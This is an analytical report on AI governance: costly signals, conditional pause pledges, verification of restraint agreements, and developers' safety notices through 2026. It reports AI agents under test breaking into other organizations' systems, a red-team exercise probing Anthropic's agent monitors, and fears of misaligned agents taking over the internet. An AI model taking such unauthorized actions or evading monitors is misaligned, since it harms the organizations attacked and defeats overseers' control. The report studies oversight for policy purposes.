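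The obvious remedy is to make the test compulsory, so that a missing result has only one explanation. Requiring developers to reveal their results without requiring them to test would be a mistake. In the example, a developer that tests and hides bad results waits 4.2 months on average, and one without a grade waits 5.8. If a developer had to reveal every result, it would wait 5 months on average whether it tested or not. It would then have no selfish reason to test, and the regulator might end up knowing less.

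Trade secrets create a similar problem. California and New York let developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A reader can't tell whether a redaction hides a valuable method or an alarming result. But developers must describe the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later find out what was hidden.

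Adding more developers may or may not help, depending on which actions are costly. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when hiding or falsifying information is costly, each sender can become more forthcoming as the others reveal more. When showing the evidence is costly, as it is for a developer that would expose its methods, each sender may leave the job to the others, and the receiver can be worse off with more senders.

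Joint restraint is also difficult because much of what a rival wants to know is that something did *not* happen. Although a developer can show the log of a test it ran, no single document proves that it isn't training another model elsewhere.

### Signals that cost something to send

A developer can also make its notice more believable by paying for it. *Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief from CSET (the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University), defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down or fails to deliver. It describes four kinds:

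| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public commitment | Promising publicly to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens next | Building large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, for as long as the commitment lasts | Accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover the money over time depending on what it does | Investing in models whose workings are easier to interpret |

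Spending a lot of money proves good intentions only if a developer with bad intentions would find the spending too expensive to copy. A testing facility may not meet that condition, because it may be just as useful to a developer that plans to race.

In the race game, suppose the danger is 0.45 and both developers will race unless one of them sends a convincing signal. If a developer that intends to hold back persuades its rival to do the same, its payoff rises from 0.61 to 3, a gain of 2.39. If a developer that secretly plans to race persuades its rival to hold back, its payoff rises from 0.61 to 2.75, a gain of 2.14. A sunk cost can distinguish the two only if it lies between 2.14 and 2.39, so the honest developer would have to give up at least about nine-tenths of what it stood to gain.

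Tying hands, or accepting a penalty for breaking a promise, is less of a burden for honest developers because they never incur the penalty. At a danger of 0.2, a developer gains 1 by breaking its promise while its rival shows restraint, so an expected penalty of more than 1 would deter it. But if a breach has only a 10% chance of being detected, the penalty must exceed 10, over three times what joint restraint is worth to the developer. A company might be unable to pay a fine that large, or a court might be unwilling to impose it.

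People seem reluctant to pay for credibility when they can avoid it. In an experiment by de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), senders could use free messages, burn money, or do both, and they mostly relied on free messages. Communication through free messages tended to break down only as the two sides' interests moved further apart, and some senders then burned money to support what they said. A version of Kartik's model with a cost of lying best fitted the observed behavior.

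### Is a delay costly if investors like it?

Investors may reward a developer that delays training, even though the delay looks like a sacrifice. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise the announcement caused.

A delay can still be a useful signal when investors reward it. Investors might value better protection against theft, or a lower chance of a disaster that would destroy the company. The delay would then be profitable for a careful company but could still be unattractive to one determined to win. But if outsiders can't see the training calendar, a company that only pretended to delay would get the same reward, because investors are responding to the announcement. Every company then has a reason to announce a delay, so a rival should learn nothing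 from the announcement.

Withholding a finished product is more convincing, since customers can see that it isn't on sale and the company loses revenue each week. A rival might still wonder whether the product was finished.

### Promises with a sanction attached

A regulator could penalize only the reckless developers that had promised to be careful, rather than every reckless developer. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this idea as a race between two developers for a prize much larger than anything they earn along the way. The race lasts about 100 rounds in the paper's main examples. Each round, a safe developer pays a cost and moves forward 1 step, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves 1.5 steps. An unsafe developer may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

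Before the race, the two can agree to play safe. The agreement takes effect only if both accept, and those willing to commit pay a further cost in every round. The model allows five strategies:

| Strategy | Willing to commit? | Behavior in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Safe if there is an agreement, otherwise unsafe; punishes a partner that cheats |
| Passive partner | Yes | The same, but never punishes |
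| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |
| Independent | No | Always safe |

Punishment slows both the cheat and the enforcer. In a second version, an outside institution punishes cheats, so the enforcer strategy is unnecessary. Han and colleagues then simulate 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most.

With these speeds, the results depend on the chance of disaster. Below 33%, recklessness benefits the developers as a group, and open risk-takers dominate. Between 33% and 78%, the developers would be better off if everyone were safe, but each is tempted to be unsafe. Enforcers dominate the lower part of this range, and independents dominate the upper part and above it. Punishing all unsafe developers, whether or not they made a promise, does worse. When punishment is effective and burdens the punisher little, it suppresses even the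 risk-taking that benefits the group, and when punishment is inefficient, much recklessness remains where safety is needed.

The arrangement works partly because developers are free to refuse. A developer that openly takes risks has no reason to pretend otherwise, so committed developers can tell from its refusal not to play safe against it. Cheats survive when punishment is inefficient. In one version, punishing a cheat slows both sides by one step per round. The cheat slows from 1.5 steps to 0.5, but a safe developer that punishes it would slow from 1 step to none.

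Two assumptions limit the model's usefulness to a regulator. The first is that a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk, which is why recklessness can count as socially desirable in the model when the risk is below 33%. That threshold would be lower if a disaster also hurt rivals or the public. The second is that the enforcer always knows when its partner has cheated. The model therefore supports promises backed by sanctions among developers that can see what the others are doing, but it doesn't show that they would work if cheating were invisible.

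### "We will pause if the others do"

A conditional promise to pause seems to protect a developer from being the only one to stop, but the condition may never be met, or nobody may be able to tell whether it has been. If developer A promises to pause once developer B does, and B promises to pause once A does, both can keep racing indefinitely without breaking their promises. Tech Trenches dismissed an earlier Anthropic pledge of this type as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will."

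More parties make the condition harder to meet. If a developer has four rivals and each is independently 90% likely to pause, the chance that all four pause is only 66%. The developer could accept three out of four, but then it has to decide which rival it can leave out.

A conditional promise to pause also requires a way to establish that the others have paused. If A relies on B's announcement, the promise is no more reliable than that unverified notice. B could announce a pause, wait for A to stop, and carry on in secret. A could also cheat, by claiming to doubt B's announcement and continuing to race. Without an agreed way to settle whether B had paused, no one could show that A had broken its promise.

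A regulator could help by setting one date for every developer to stop and deciding in advance what evidence would count as compliance. This would solve the problem of who moves first. The regulator would still need to obtain that evidence, and the developers would still need protection from antitrust law.

### When a weak rule is worse than none

Legislators who start with a modest safety requirement, planning to strengthen it later, can make products less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show how this can happen in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, using a model of two companies. One creates a general-purpose AI model and chooses how much safety to build in. The other adapts it for a particular use and can add more. The companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product.

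A small example using the paper's formulas shows the problem. Each company earns 1 for every unit of safety in the final product and pays the square of the number of units it adds. In the paper, the companies bargain over how to divide the revenue, but here the division is fixed.

| Rule | Creator adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
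| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Final product must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Creator must reach 0.6 and final product 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A minimum of 0.8 makes the product less safe, even though the companies already reach 1.0 without it. If the creator adds nothing, the law now forces the specialist to make up most of the difference, which saves the creator money. Laufer and colleagues find this effect in a wide range of settings.

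The stronger rule raises both safety and profits. Each company would add more safety if the other did too, but neither can trust the other to do so. The rule acts as a commitment device by binding both at once. Competing developers aren't partners in a supply chain, as these companies are, but they could be in the same position if the danger made their race a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would still want to escape the rule while its rivals obeyed it. Laufer and colleagues assume strict penalties for any company that falls short, so somebody has to measure how much safety each one has provided.

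## How much verification does joint restraint need?

Joint restraint can work even if inspectors miss some cheating, but they must catch some of it while the other parties can still respond. How often they need to catch it depends on what a party stands to gain by cheating, what it loses if caught, and how long a secret advance takes to become a decisive lead.

### How much detection is enough to deter

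In the economics working paper *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much verification is needed when two countries agree to stop making their AI more capable while continuing safety research. One country is six months ahead of the other. As before, *C*, *T* and *R* are the payoffs from joint restraint, racing alone and a mutual race. *S* is the payoff for a country that waits while its rival advances. Gan assumes that *T* > *C* > *R* > *S*, so without monitoring the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

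Monitoring produces findings, which are public discoveries that a country is secretly advancing. If a country cheats, findings arrive at random at an average rate of *m* per month. The response window, *w*, is the number of months in which the other country can still restart its own program in time. In a short period of length *h*, the chance of no finding is about 1 − *mh*. Multiplying these chances over the whole window gives *e*⁻ᵐʷ as the chance of no finding, so the cheating is caught in time with probability 1 − *e*⁻ᵐʷ.

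A cheat that is caught in time gets *R*, because its rival restarts and both race. Otherwise it gets *T*. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

*C* ≥ (1 − *e*⁻ᵐʷ)*R* + *e*⁻ᵐʷ*T*.

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives the minimum rate of findings:

*m* ≥ ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]/*w*.

There is also a maximum rate, because each country has to pay for the monitoring. If a rate of one finding per month costs *u*, any rate above (*C* − *R*)/*u* costs a country more than the agreement is worth to it. A voluntary agreement is possible only if the minimum rate is no higher than the maximum.

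In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 to each country and control over advanced AI is worth another 4. The countries share control equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both hold back, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are then:

- *C* = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- *T* = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- *R* = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
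- *S* = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

With a response window of 12 months, the minimum rate is ln(2.2/1.5)/12, or about 0.032 findings per month. At that rate, a finding takes 31 months on average, and inspectors have only a 32% chance of catching cheating in time. That is enough to deter cheating, because it gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught.

Verification that is sufficient to deter a breakout may not be sufficient to stop one. A government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it misjudged the odds, would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take 0.19 findings per month, six times as many as deterrence requires. But Gan sets *u* at 27, so neither country will accept more than about 0.056 per month, which gives a 49% chance of catching a cheat in time. In this example, no voluntary agreement could make a breakout more likely to fail than to succeed.

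By the same formula, inspectors in the earlier race game would need a 52% chance of catching a cheat in time at a danger of 0.1, 37% at 0.2 and 20% at 0.3. Above 0.4, a developer that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to cheat. A believable warning can therefore reduce the verification that restraint needs, even when the danger is too low to stop the race by itself.

### Why growing computing power ends the agreement

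During the pause both countries keep installing AI chips, and in Gan's example their computing power doubles every six months. The follower stays just as far behind in capability. But the later it starts to cheat, the more chips it can use, and the less time it needs to overtake the leader, which is still pausing.

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice its six-month lag. It initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less left to learn as it gets closer.

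| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Findings needed per month | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Each country would get a payoff of 1.0 from a race, so the agreement is barely worth having at month 18. It stops being worth its cost at month 18.9, when the response window has shrunk to 6.89 months. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that date, but neither country would be willing to pay for it.

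Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause. The schedule, rather than cost, ends the agreement then, because the leader would restart on time before a cheat could catch up and the game no longer applies. Doubling the cost instead means the countries never reach an agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart its program, or if computing power doubles every three months, the last workable date is month 10.9.

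An agreement can also last longer if it requires the follower to match the leader's safety research. This makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, and cooperation in the model lasts until month 25.5. Limiting the production of new chips should also help, since growth in computing power shortens the window. Gan presents the model as a test for Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would pause for five years.

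The main example in Gan's model may be too optimistic for closely matched rivals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither side would buy at the original cost. The model is about countries, but Amodei says the top American AI companies have narrow leads, so they seem closer to these rivals than to the pair in the main example.

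### What the model takes for granted

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so neither the 32% nor the 18.9 months is a forecast. Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. A real inspector might raise a false alarm, and a government that learned of cheating from a spy might keep quiet to protect its source. Either problem would make the response less reliable.

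A cheat must also believe that its rival would restart. In the main example the rival would, because its payoff is 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting. But Gan also tests the much higher risks in the scenario behind the model, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than race, so a cheat would have nothing to fear from being caught. After about six months of safety research, a race is safe enough for the threat to restart to be believable, but the response window soon becomes too short, so the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

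A temporary lead is also decisive in the model. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the beginning overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. If only the final result mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating, and much less monitoring might be enough.

### What inspectors can check now

Inspectors can check some of the claims in a safety notice much more easily than others:

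| Claim | How to check it | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| "We have this many chips at these sites" | Count them and compare the total with chipmakers' records | Chips at undeclared sites |
| "This training run used this much computing power" | Rerun parts of the declared work | A run the developer never declared |
| "The model passed this test" | Repeat the test on the model inside the company | A more capable model that the developer did not show |
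| "We control the AI agents we use internally" | Try to evade the controls, read logs and interview staff | Activity that the logs do not record |
| "We have paused training" | Monitor the declared chips or switch them off | Training elsewhere and small experiments |

Most of these checks work well only on what a developer has declared. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. They expect that inspectors could control a declared site using cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work. If doubts remained, the inspectors could have the chips switched off. New chips are also relatively easy to track, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI processors and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need.

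Switching chips off is a crude solution, since the same chips could be serving customers. Better tools are still in development. Of the 20 mechanisms reviewed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), those most needed to verify a treaty are not ready, including meters built into chips, proofs of what a training run did, and hardware off-switches. Another project, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), aims to record all data entering and leaving a cluster of chips without relying on a processor that both sides trust. This record would be raw evidence of how a declared cluster was used, but would not help find undeclared clusters.

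Hidden sites are the hardest part of verification. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders can still find most sites with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, if nobody is trying to hide them. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. One program for detecting data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter shipping container and doesn't look unusual.

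Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape detection if its owner actively conceals it. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Their estimates rely on public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

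Research is even easier to hide than training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop about half the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them, which makes the research easier to detect.

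Inspectors also cannot confirm that a developer has deleted a model. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that the largest openly available models take up only about one terabyte, so they are easy to copy. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. A pause is therefore much easier to verify before a dangerous model exists than after.

### Assessors inside the companies

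Outside evaluators have usually tested finished models through the kind of interface customers use, so they could not see how a company uses its models internally or whether it is training another. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent assessors about as much access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. Nuclear power plants and banks already have on-site inspectors.

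Two trials have shown what such assessors can do. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to evade some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Their team spent six days at OpenAI but could not question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. It also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

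Charnock and colleagues recommend permanent arrangements instead of short visits:

- *Access:* Assessors get any information they request unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, which it must explain to them.
- *Independence:* The two sides agree in advance on access, security and legal protection. Assessors have the final say over their reports.
- *Disclosure:* Assessors publish detailed findings at least every three months. The company may remove sensitive information but not unfavorable conclusions, and the assessors say whether any removal affects those conclusions.
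- *Escalation:* A senior employee must respond to the findings. Serious unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, and to the government if that fails.

The rule on disclosure addresses Tech Trenches' complaint about the redactions in METR's earlier review of Anthropic. Escalation matters more for joint restraint. If an assessor discovers that a company has broken a pause and tells only that company's board, the company's rivals will think it is still pausing. In Gan's model, the finding deters cheating only because the other side learns of it and ends its own pause.

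Charnock and colleagues focus on how companies manage the risks of using AI internally, but suggest that assessors could later check promises to slow down. An assessor could compare a promised delay with the company's training schedule and records of its chip use. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit such assessors. But an assessor at one company cannot tell whether another company or a government is secretly training a model.

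### The claim that restraint is unverifiable

In a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI development is "fundamentally unverifiable" because models are software that anyone can copy instantly, training can take place in secret, and civilian and military AI use the same technology. By contrast, Dasdan says, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons need facilities that others can observe.

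Small AI experiments and finished models are hard to monitor, but the chips and electricity needed to train the largest models are easier to track. Some older weapons were also hard to monitor. The Soviet Union, for example, hid a biological weapons program.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They argue that a superintelligence project would need massive new data centers, which satellites could detect, and that imperfect verification would be enough. In a trust dilemma, verification only has to give each country enough confidence in its rival. Gan's result strengthens part of this argument by showing that imperfect verification can work even in a prisoner's dilemma, but it does not show that the necessary chance of detection is achievable when a country is hiding its chips.

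The optimistic case may also weaken over time. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips now would need 10,000 after about two years on the lowest estimate, or seven months on the highest. Detection starts to become unreliable at that size. Developers may also learn to spread one training run across many small sites.

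Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking and concentrating chips before they decide whether to restrain AI. He argues that it may be impossible to regain control of the chips once they are widely scattered.

### Inspections that expose secrets

Verification can also fail because it reveals too much. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that inspections must show enough to prove that a country is complying but not so much that they endanger its security. A country that lets inspectors search a military base for forbidden weapons may also reveal its permitted weapons and how to attack them. A country may prefer an arms race if no inspection can prove its compliance without endangering its security.

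The same problem arises with AI chips. Barnett notes that governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centers, and a rival then could not rule out secret training there. Companies have similar worries about trade secrets, because an inspector looking for forbidden training may also learn how they train their models.

Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, not this loss of security. If the loss grows in proportion to the monitoring, a loss equal to about three-quarters of the original cost would be enough to prevent an agreement even at the start of the pause. More intrusive inspections can therefore make an agreement less likely even if they make cheating easier to catch.

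Katzke and Futerman think the problem is manageable for superintelligence. Following work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, they argue that arms control is most likely to succeed when a forbidden technology is easy to tell apart from permitted ones and is not yet part of a country's economy or armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition, but a superintelligence project might meet both. They suggest that governments keep the largest training clusters away from the chips that run military AI, so that inspectors can visit the clusters without seeing the military chips. This would be harder if small or scattered clusters were enough for training.

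Inspectors can also limit what they learn. Scher suggests using AI to review a company's code and report only possible violations, although both sides would need assurance that the AI was reliable and had seen the right code. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising assessors, restricting what they take off-site, and making them wait before working for a competitor.

### How notices and inspections help each other

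An unverified declaration can make inspection much easier. If every developer lists its chips, sites and planned training runs, inspectors have specific claims to test. They can also treat any large cluster missing from the list as a violation without proving what it was used for. And if a developer declares 80,000 chips but chipmakers' records show it received 100,000, inspectors know to look for the other 20,000.

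Random inspections give a developer a reason to make its declaration accurate. Suppose there are 100 declared clusters and a cheat uses one of them for forbidden training. If inspectors examine four at random each month and always recognize such training, they have a 39% chance of catching the cheat within 12 months, which is more than the 32% needed in Gan's example. When the response window has shrunk to seven months, they need to examine six clusters a month. These inspections can't catch a cheat that trains at an undeclared site, so the search for hidden chips has to continue too.

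Inspections can also make promises more useful. In Gan's model, both sides racing remains an equilibrium however much monitoring they buy, because neither wants to be the only one holding back. But monitoring changes what happens when they trust each other. With 0.05 findings per month and a 12-month response window, the payoffs before the cost of monitoring are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival cheats |
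|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 2.50 | 0.78 |
| Cheat | 2.21 | 1.00 |

The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, so a country now prefers to hold back if it is at least 43% sure that its rival will do the same. A promise from the rival might give it that confidence. Aumann's objection to such promises still applies, but a country that expects its rival to hold back now has a reason to keep its own promise.

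Inspectors can check a specific notice more easily than a vague one. If a developer writes "These 20,000 chips will not train a new model before 15 January", inspectors know what to watch and until when, whereas "We will train more carefully" gives them nothing definite to test. Scher also proposes that at least five employees from different parts of a company regularly sign statements that it is doing no forbidden research. These statements would still be unverified when the employees signed them, but a company that wanted to lie would have to involve more people, any of whom might later talk to an inspector.

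## What have AI developers' notices led to so far?

By December 2026, AI developers were reporting on their models to governments, auditors and the public through several channels. Some let outsiders test a model themselves, while in the others the recipients depended mainly on someone's account of what happened.

| Channel | Who tells whom | What the receiver can check | What follows a bad report | Has another party held back because of it? |
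|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements | Five developers give unreleased models to the Commerce Department | The model itself | No automatic penalty | No known voluntary case |
| US cyber-testing framework | Developers that accept the government's invitation | The model's hacking ability | Undecided in August | No known case |
| UK pre-release tests | Developers give models to the AI Security Institute | The model itself | Advice to the developer | No known case |
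| EU AI Act | Developers report to the European Commission | Documents, and the model if the Commission demands access | Possible fines or withdrawal from the market | No known case |
| US-China hotline | Each government tells the other | Little beyond its own intelligence | Nothing binding | No known case |
| White House accord | Six companies answer to their own auditors and boards | Internal controls, through the auditor | The company should fix the problem | No, and the accord does not ask anyone to slow down |
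| Public notices | Developers tell everyone | Releases, but not training schedules | Criticism, and sometimes lawsuits | OpenAI matched a promise about evaluators, but no known delay |

### Testers who can examine a model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models for skills useful in cyberattacks and in making biological or chemical weapons. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI access to their models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments.

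CAISI's testers observe directly what a model does, so a developer can't simply misreport the result. The developer could still give them a weaker model than the one it uses internally. Rivals learn of a bad result only if someone publishes it or acts on it.

Theories of mediation assume a mediator that everyone trusts, and CAISI does not yet have that trust. It has no permanent legal standing. Its previous director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days, and the *Washington Post* reported that White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. At the time, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon that had led to two lawsuits, both unresolved. A company in that position might hesitate to confide in CAISI, which is part of the same government.

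The government finished a second voluntary arrangement by early August. It grew out of an executive order of 2 June and invites developers to have their models' hacking abilities assessed before wide release (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Officials were still discussing the next steps.

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests some leading models before release, by agreement with their developers. It can share its findings with the developer and publish them, but it cannot block a release.

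American officials have had to improvise when a model worried them. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu found it awkward that the Commerce Department had to use an export law to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from the public temporarily. Officials then delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which had similar capabilities. This is the clearest case so far of concern about one developer's models holding back another developer. It took government pressure, so OpenAI did not have to believe anything Anthropic had announced or trust Anthropic to wait.

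Two bills introduced in July would give officials clearer powers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which would license independent assessors and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems. According to Mandiner, they would also have to report incidents to the government and set up a formal response, ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete stop. Under such a law, a report of danger could trigger restraint through a procedure known in advance.

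### Reports that rest on someone's word

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and order it off the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act also requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training, so the notice may arrive before training ends. That would help a regulator trying to coordinate a pause, because it would know of runs that rivals had not announced. But the developer does not have to wait for an answer, and one that trained a model in secret would not send a notice.

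The United States and China took steps in September towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his November essay. If one government used the hotline to warn the other that a model had escaped its developer's control, each would know that the other knew of the danger, which matters in a stag hunt. But the receiver would still have to decide whether the warning was true or a ruse to slow it down, and neither government would have promised restraint.

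### What became of earlier promises

AI developers have a short and mixed record on voluntary promises. In July 2023 the Biden administration published commitments by leading companies to test their models, share information and develop ways to detect AI-generated content. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* summarizes a review by *MIT Technology Review* a year later. The review found progress on testing, cybersecurity and watermarks, but companies had more to do on publicly reporting their systems' capabilities and giving outsiders a way to report problems. Those two promises are among the most relevant to safety notices.

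In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over half the available points. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero in that category. A zero could mean that a company had done nothing or that it had not disclosed its security measures, so an outsider can tell little from the score. FedScoop notes that even where companies did what they had promised, it is unclear whether the promise was the reason.

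In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its best-known promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It reasoned as a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the replacement policy, in which Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

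Amodei claimed in October, in a post quoted by Tech Trenches, that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If so, Anthropic began one of its longest periods of restraint in the same month that it withdrew its promise to pause. Its written policy was therefore a poor guide for rivals to what it would do. Because the restraint became public only later, it could not have encouraged anyone to match it in February.

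In June the company asked for a collective arrangement instead. Quartz (2026) reports that Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, called for a mechanism for developers and governments to slow or temporarily pause together.

In China, a governance center at Fudan University responded to the proposal by noting that any pause would require the leading laboratories in several countries to stop at the same time, under effective verification, so both the United States and China would have to take part. It also described the proposal as part of a long-term company strategy that included defense work, cybersecurity and lobbying. A Chinese developer that saw the proposal this way would have discounted Anthropic's warning as a competitor's positioning.

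### Incidents and pauses in the summer

Most of the restraint of summer 2026 followed a series of break-ins by AI models under test. KTVU gives the dates on which the public learned of them:

- OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion a week earlier.
- Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organizations. Its staff had found this by going through 141,000 test runs.
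- Meta's Muse model broke into another company's systems, and the case became public on 5 August.
- Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

The developers' notices were often slow. In OpenAI's case, the victim noticed first. Google disclosed the break-ins about four months after they happened, and only after a newspaper had asked. During those months its rivals were deciding how to run similar tests, so an early warning might have helped them.

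OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. Its president, Greg Brockman, later said it had also paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security drive after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Anthropic then became the second of the leading developers to reveal a training pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, gave pretraining researchers security work, and stopped developing new product features.

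Each reassigned team at Anthropic had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. Anthropic set these criteria for its own staff and judged whether they had met them. *Coordinated Pausing* also makes the end of a pause depend on meeting standards, but its standards apply to several developers at once. Axios observed that both companies were slowing some work but "neither is stopping".

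### Amodei's September essay and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI was increasingly helping to build better AI, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet.

He also asked every leading developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. This addresses a weakness of danger reports in the race game, where a developer changes course only if it thinks a report applies to its own work. Amodei supported the point by admitting that Anthropic had suffered similar, less severe incidents. Because the admission was embarrassing, rivals had more reason to believe it than a warning about OpenAI alone.

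His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, without waiting for others.

Within days, according to WLRN, the leaders of three rivals agreed with the call to slow down: OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said Congress should not rush. Political support for a binding rule was therefore much weaker than the companies' support for slowing down.

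ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called the evaluator plan a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. He added that OpenAI could address safety without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption. The company had also decided not to list its shares in 2026 while its safety work continued.

Giving evaluators access makes a later promise to slow down easier to check, but it doesn't itself slow development. Companies may also give less access than they promised. thezvi writes that the commitment "has not entirely survived contact with reality", because companies have intellectual property to protect and find full access expensive and annoying. Evaluators can still judge better than a rival whether a company is telling the truth, as long as the company's exceptions to access don't cover the evidence they need.

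### The White House accord

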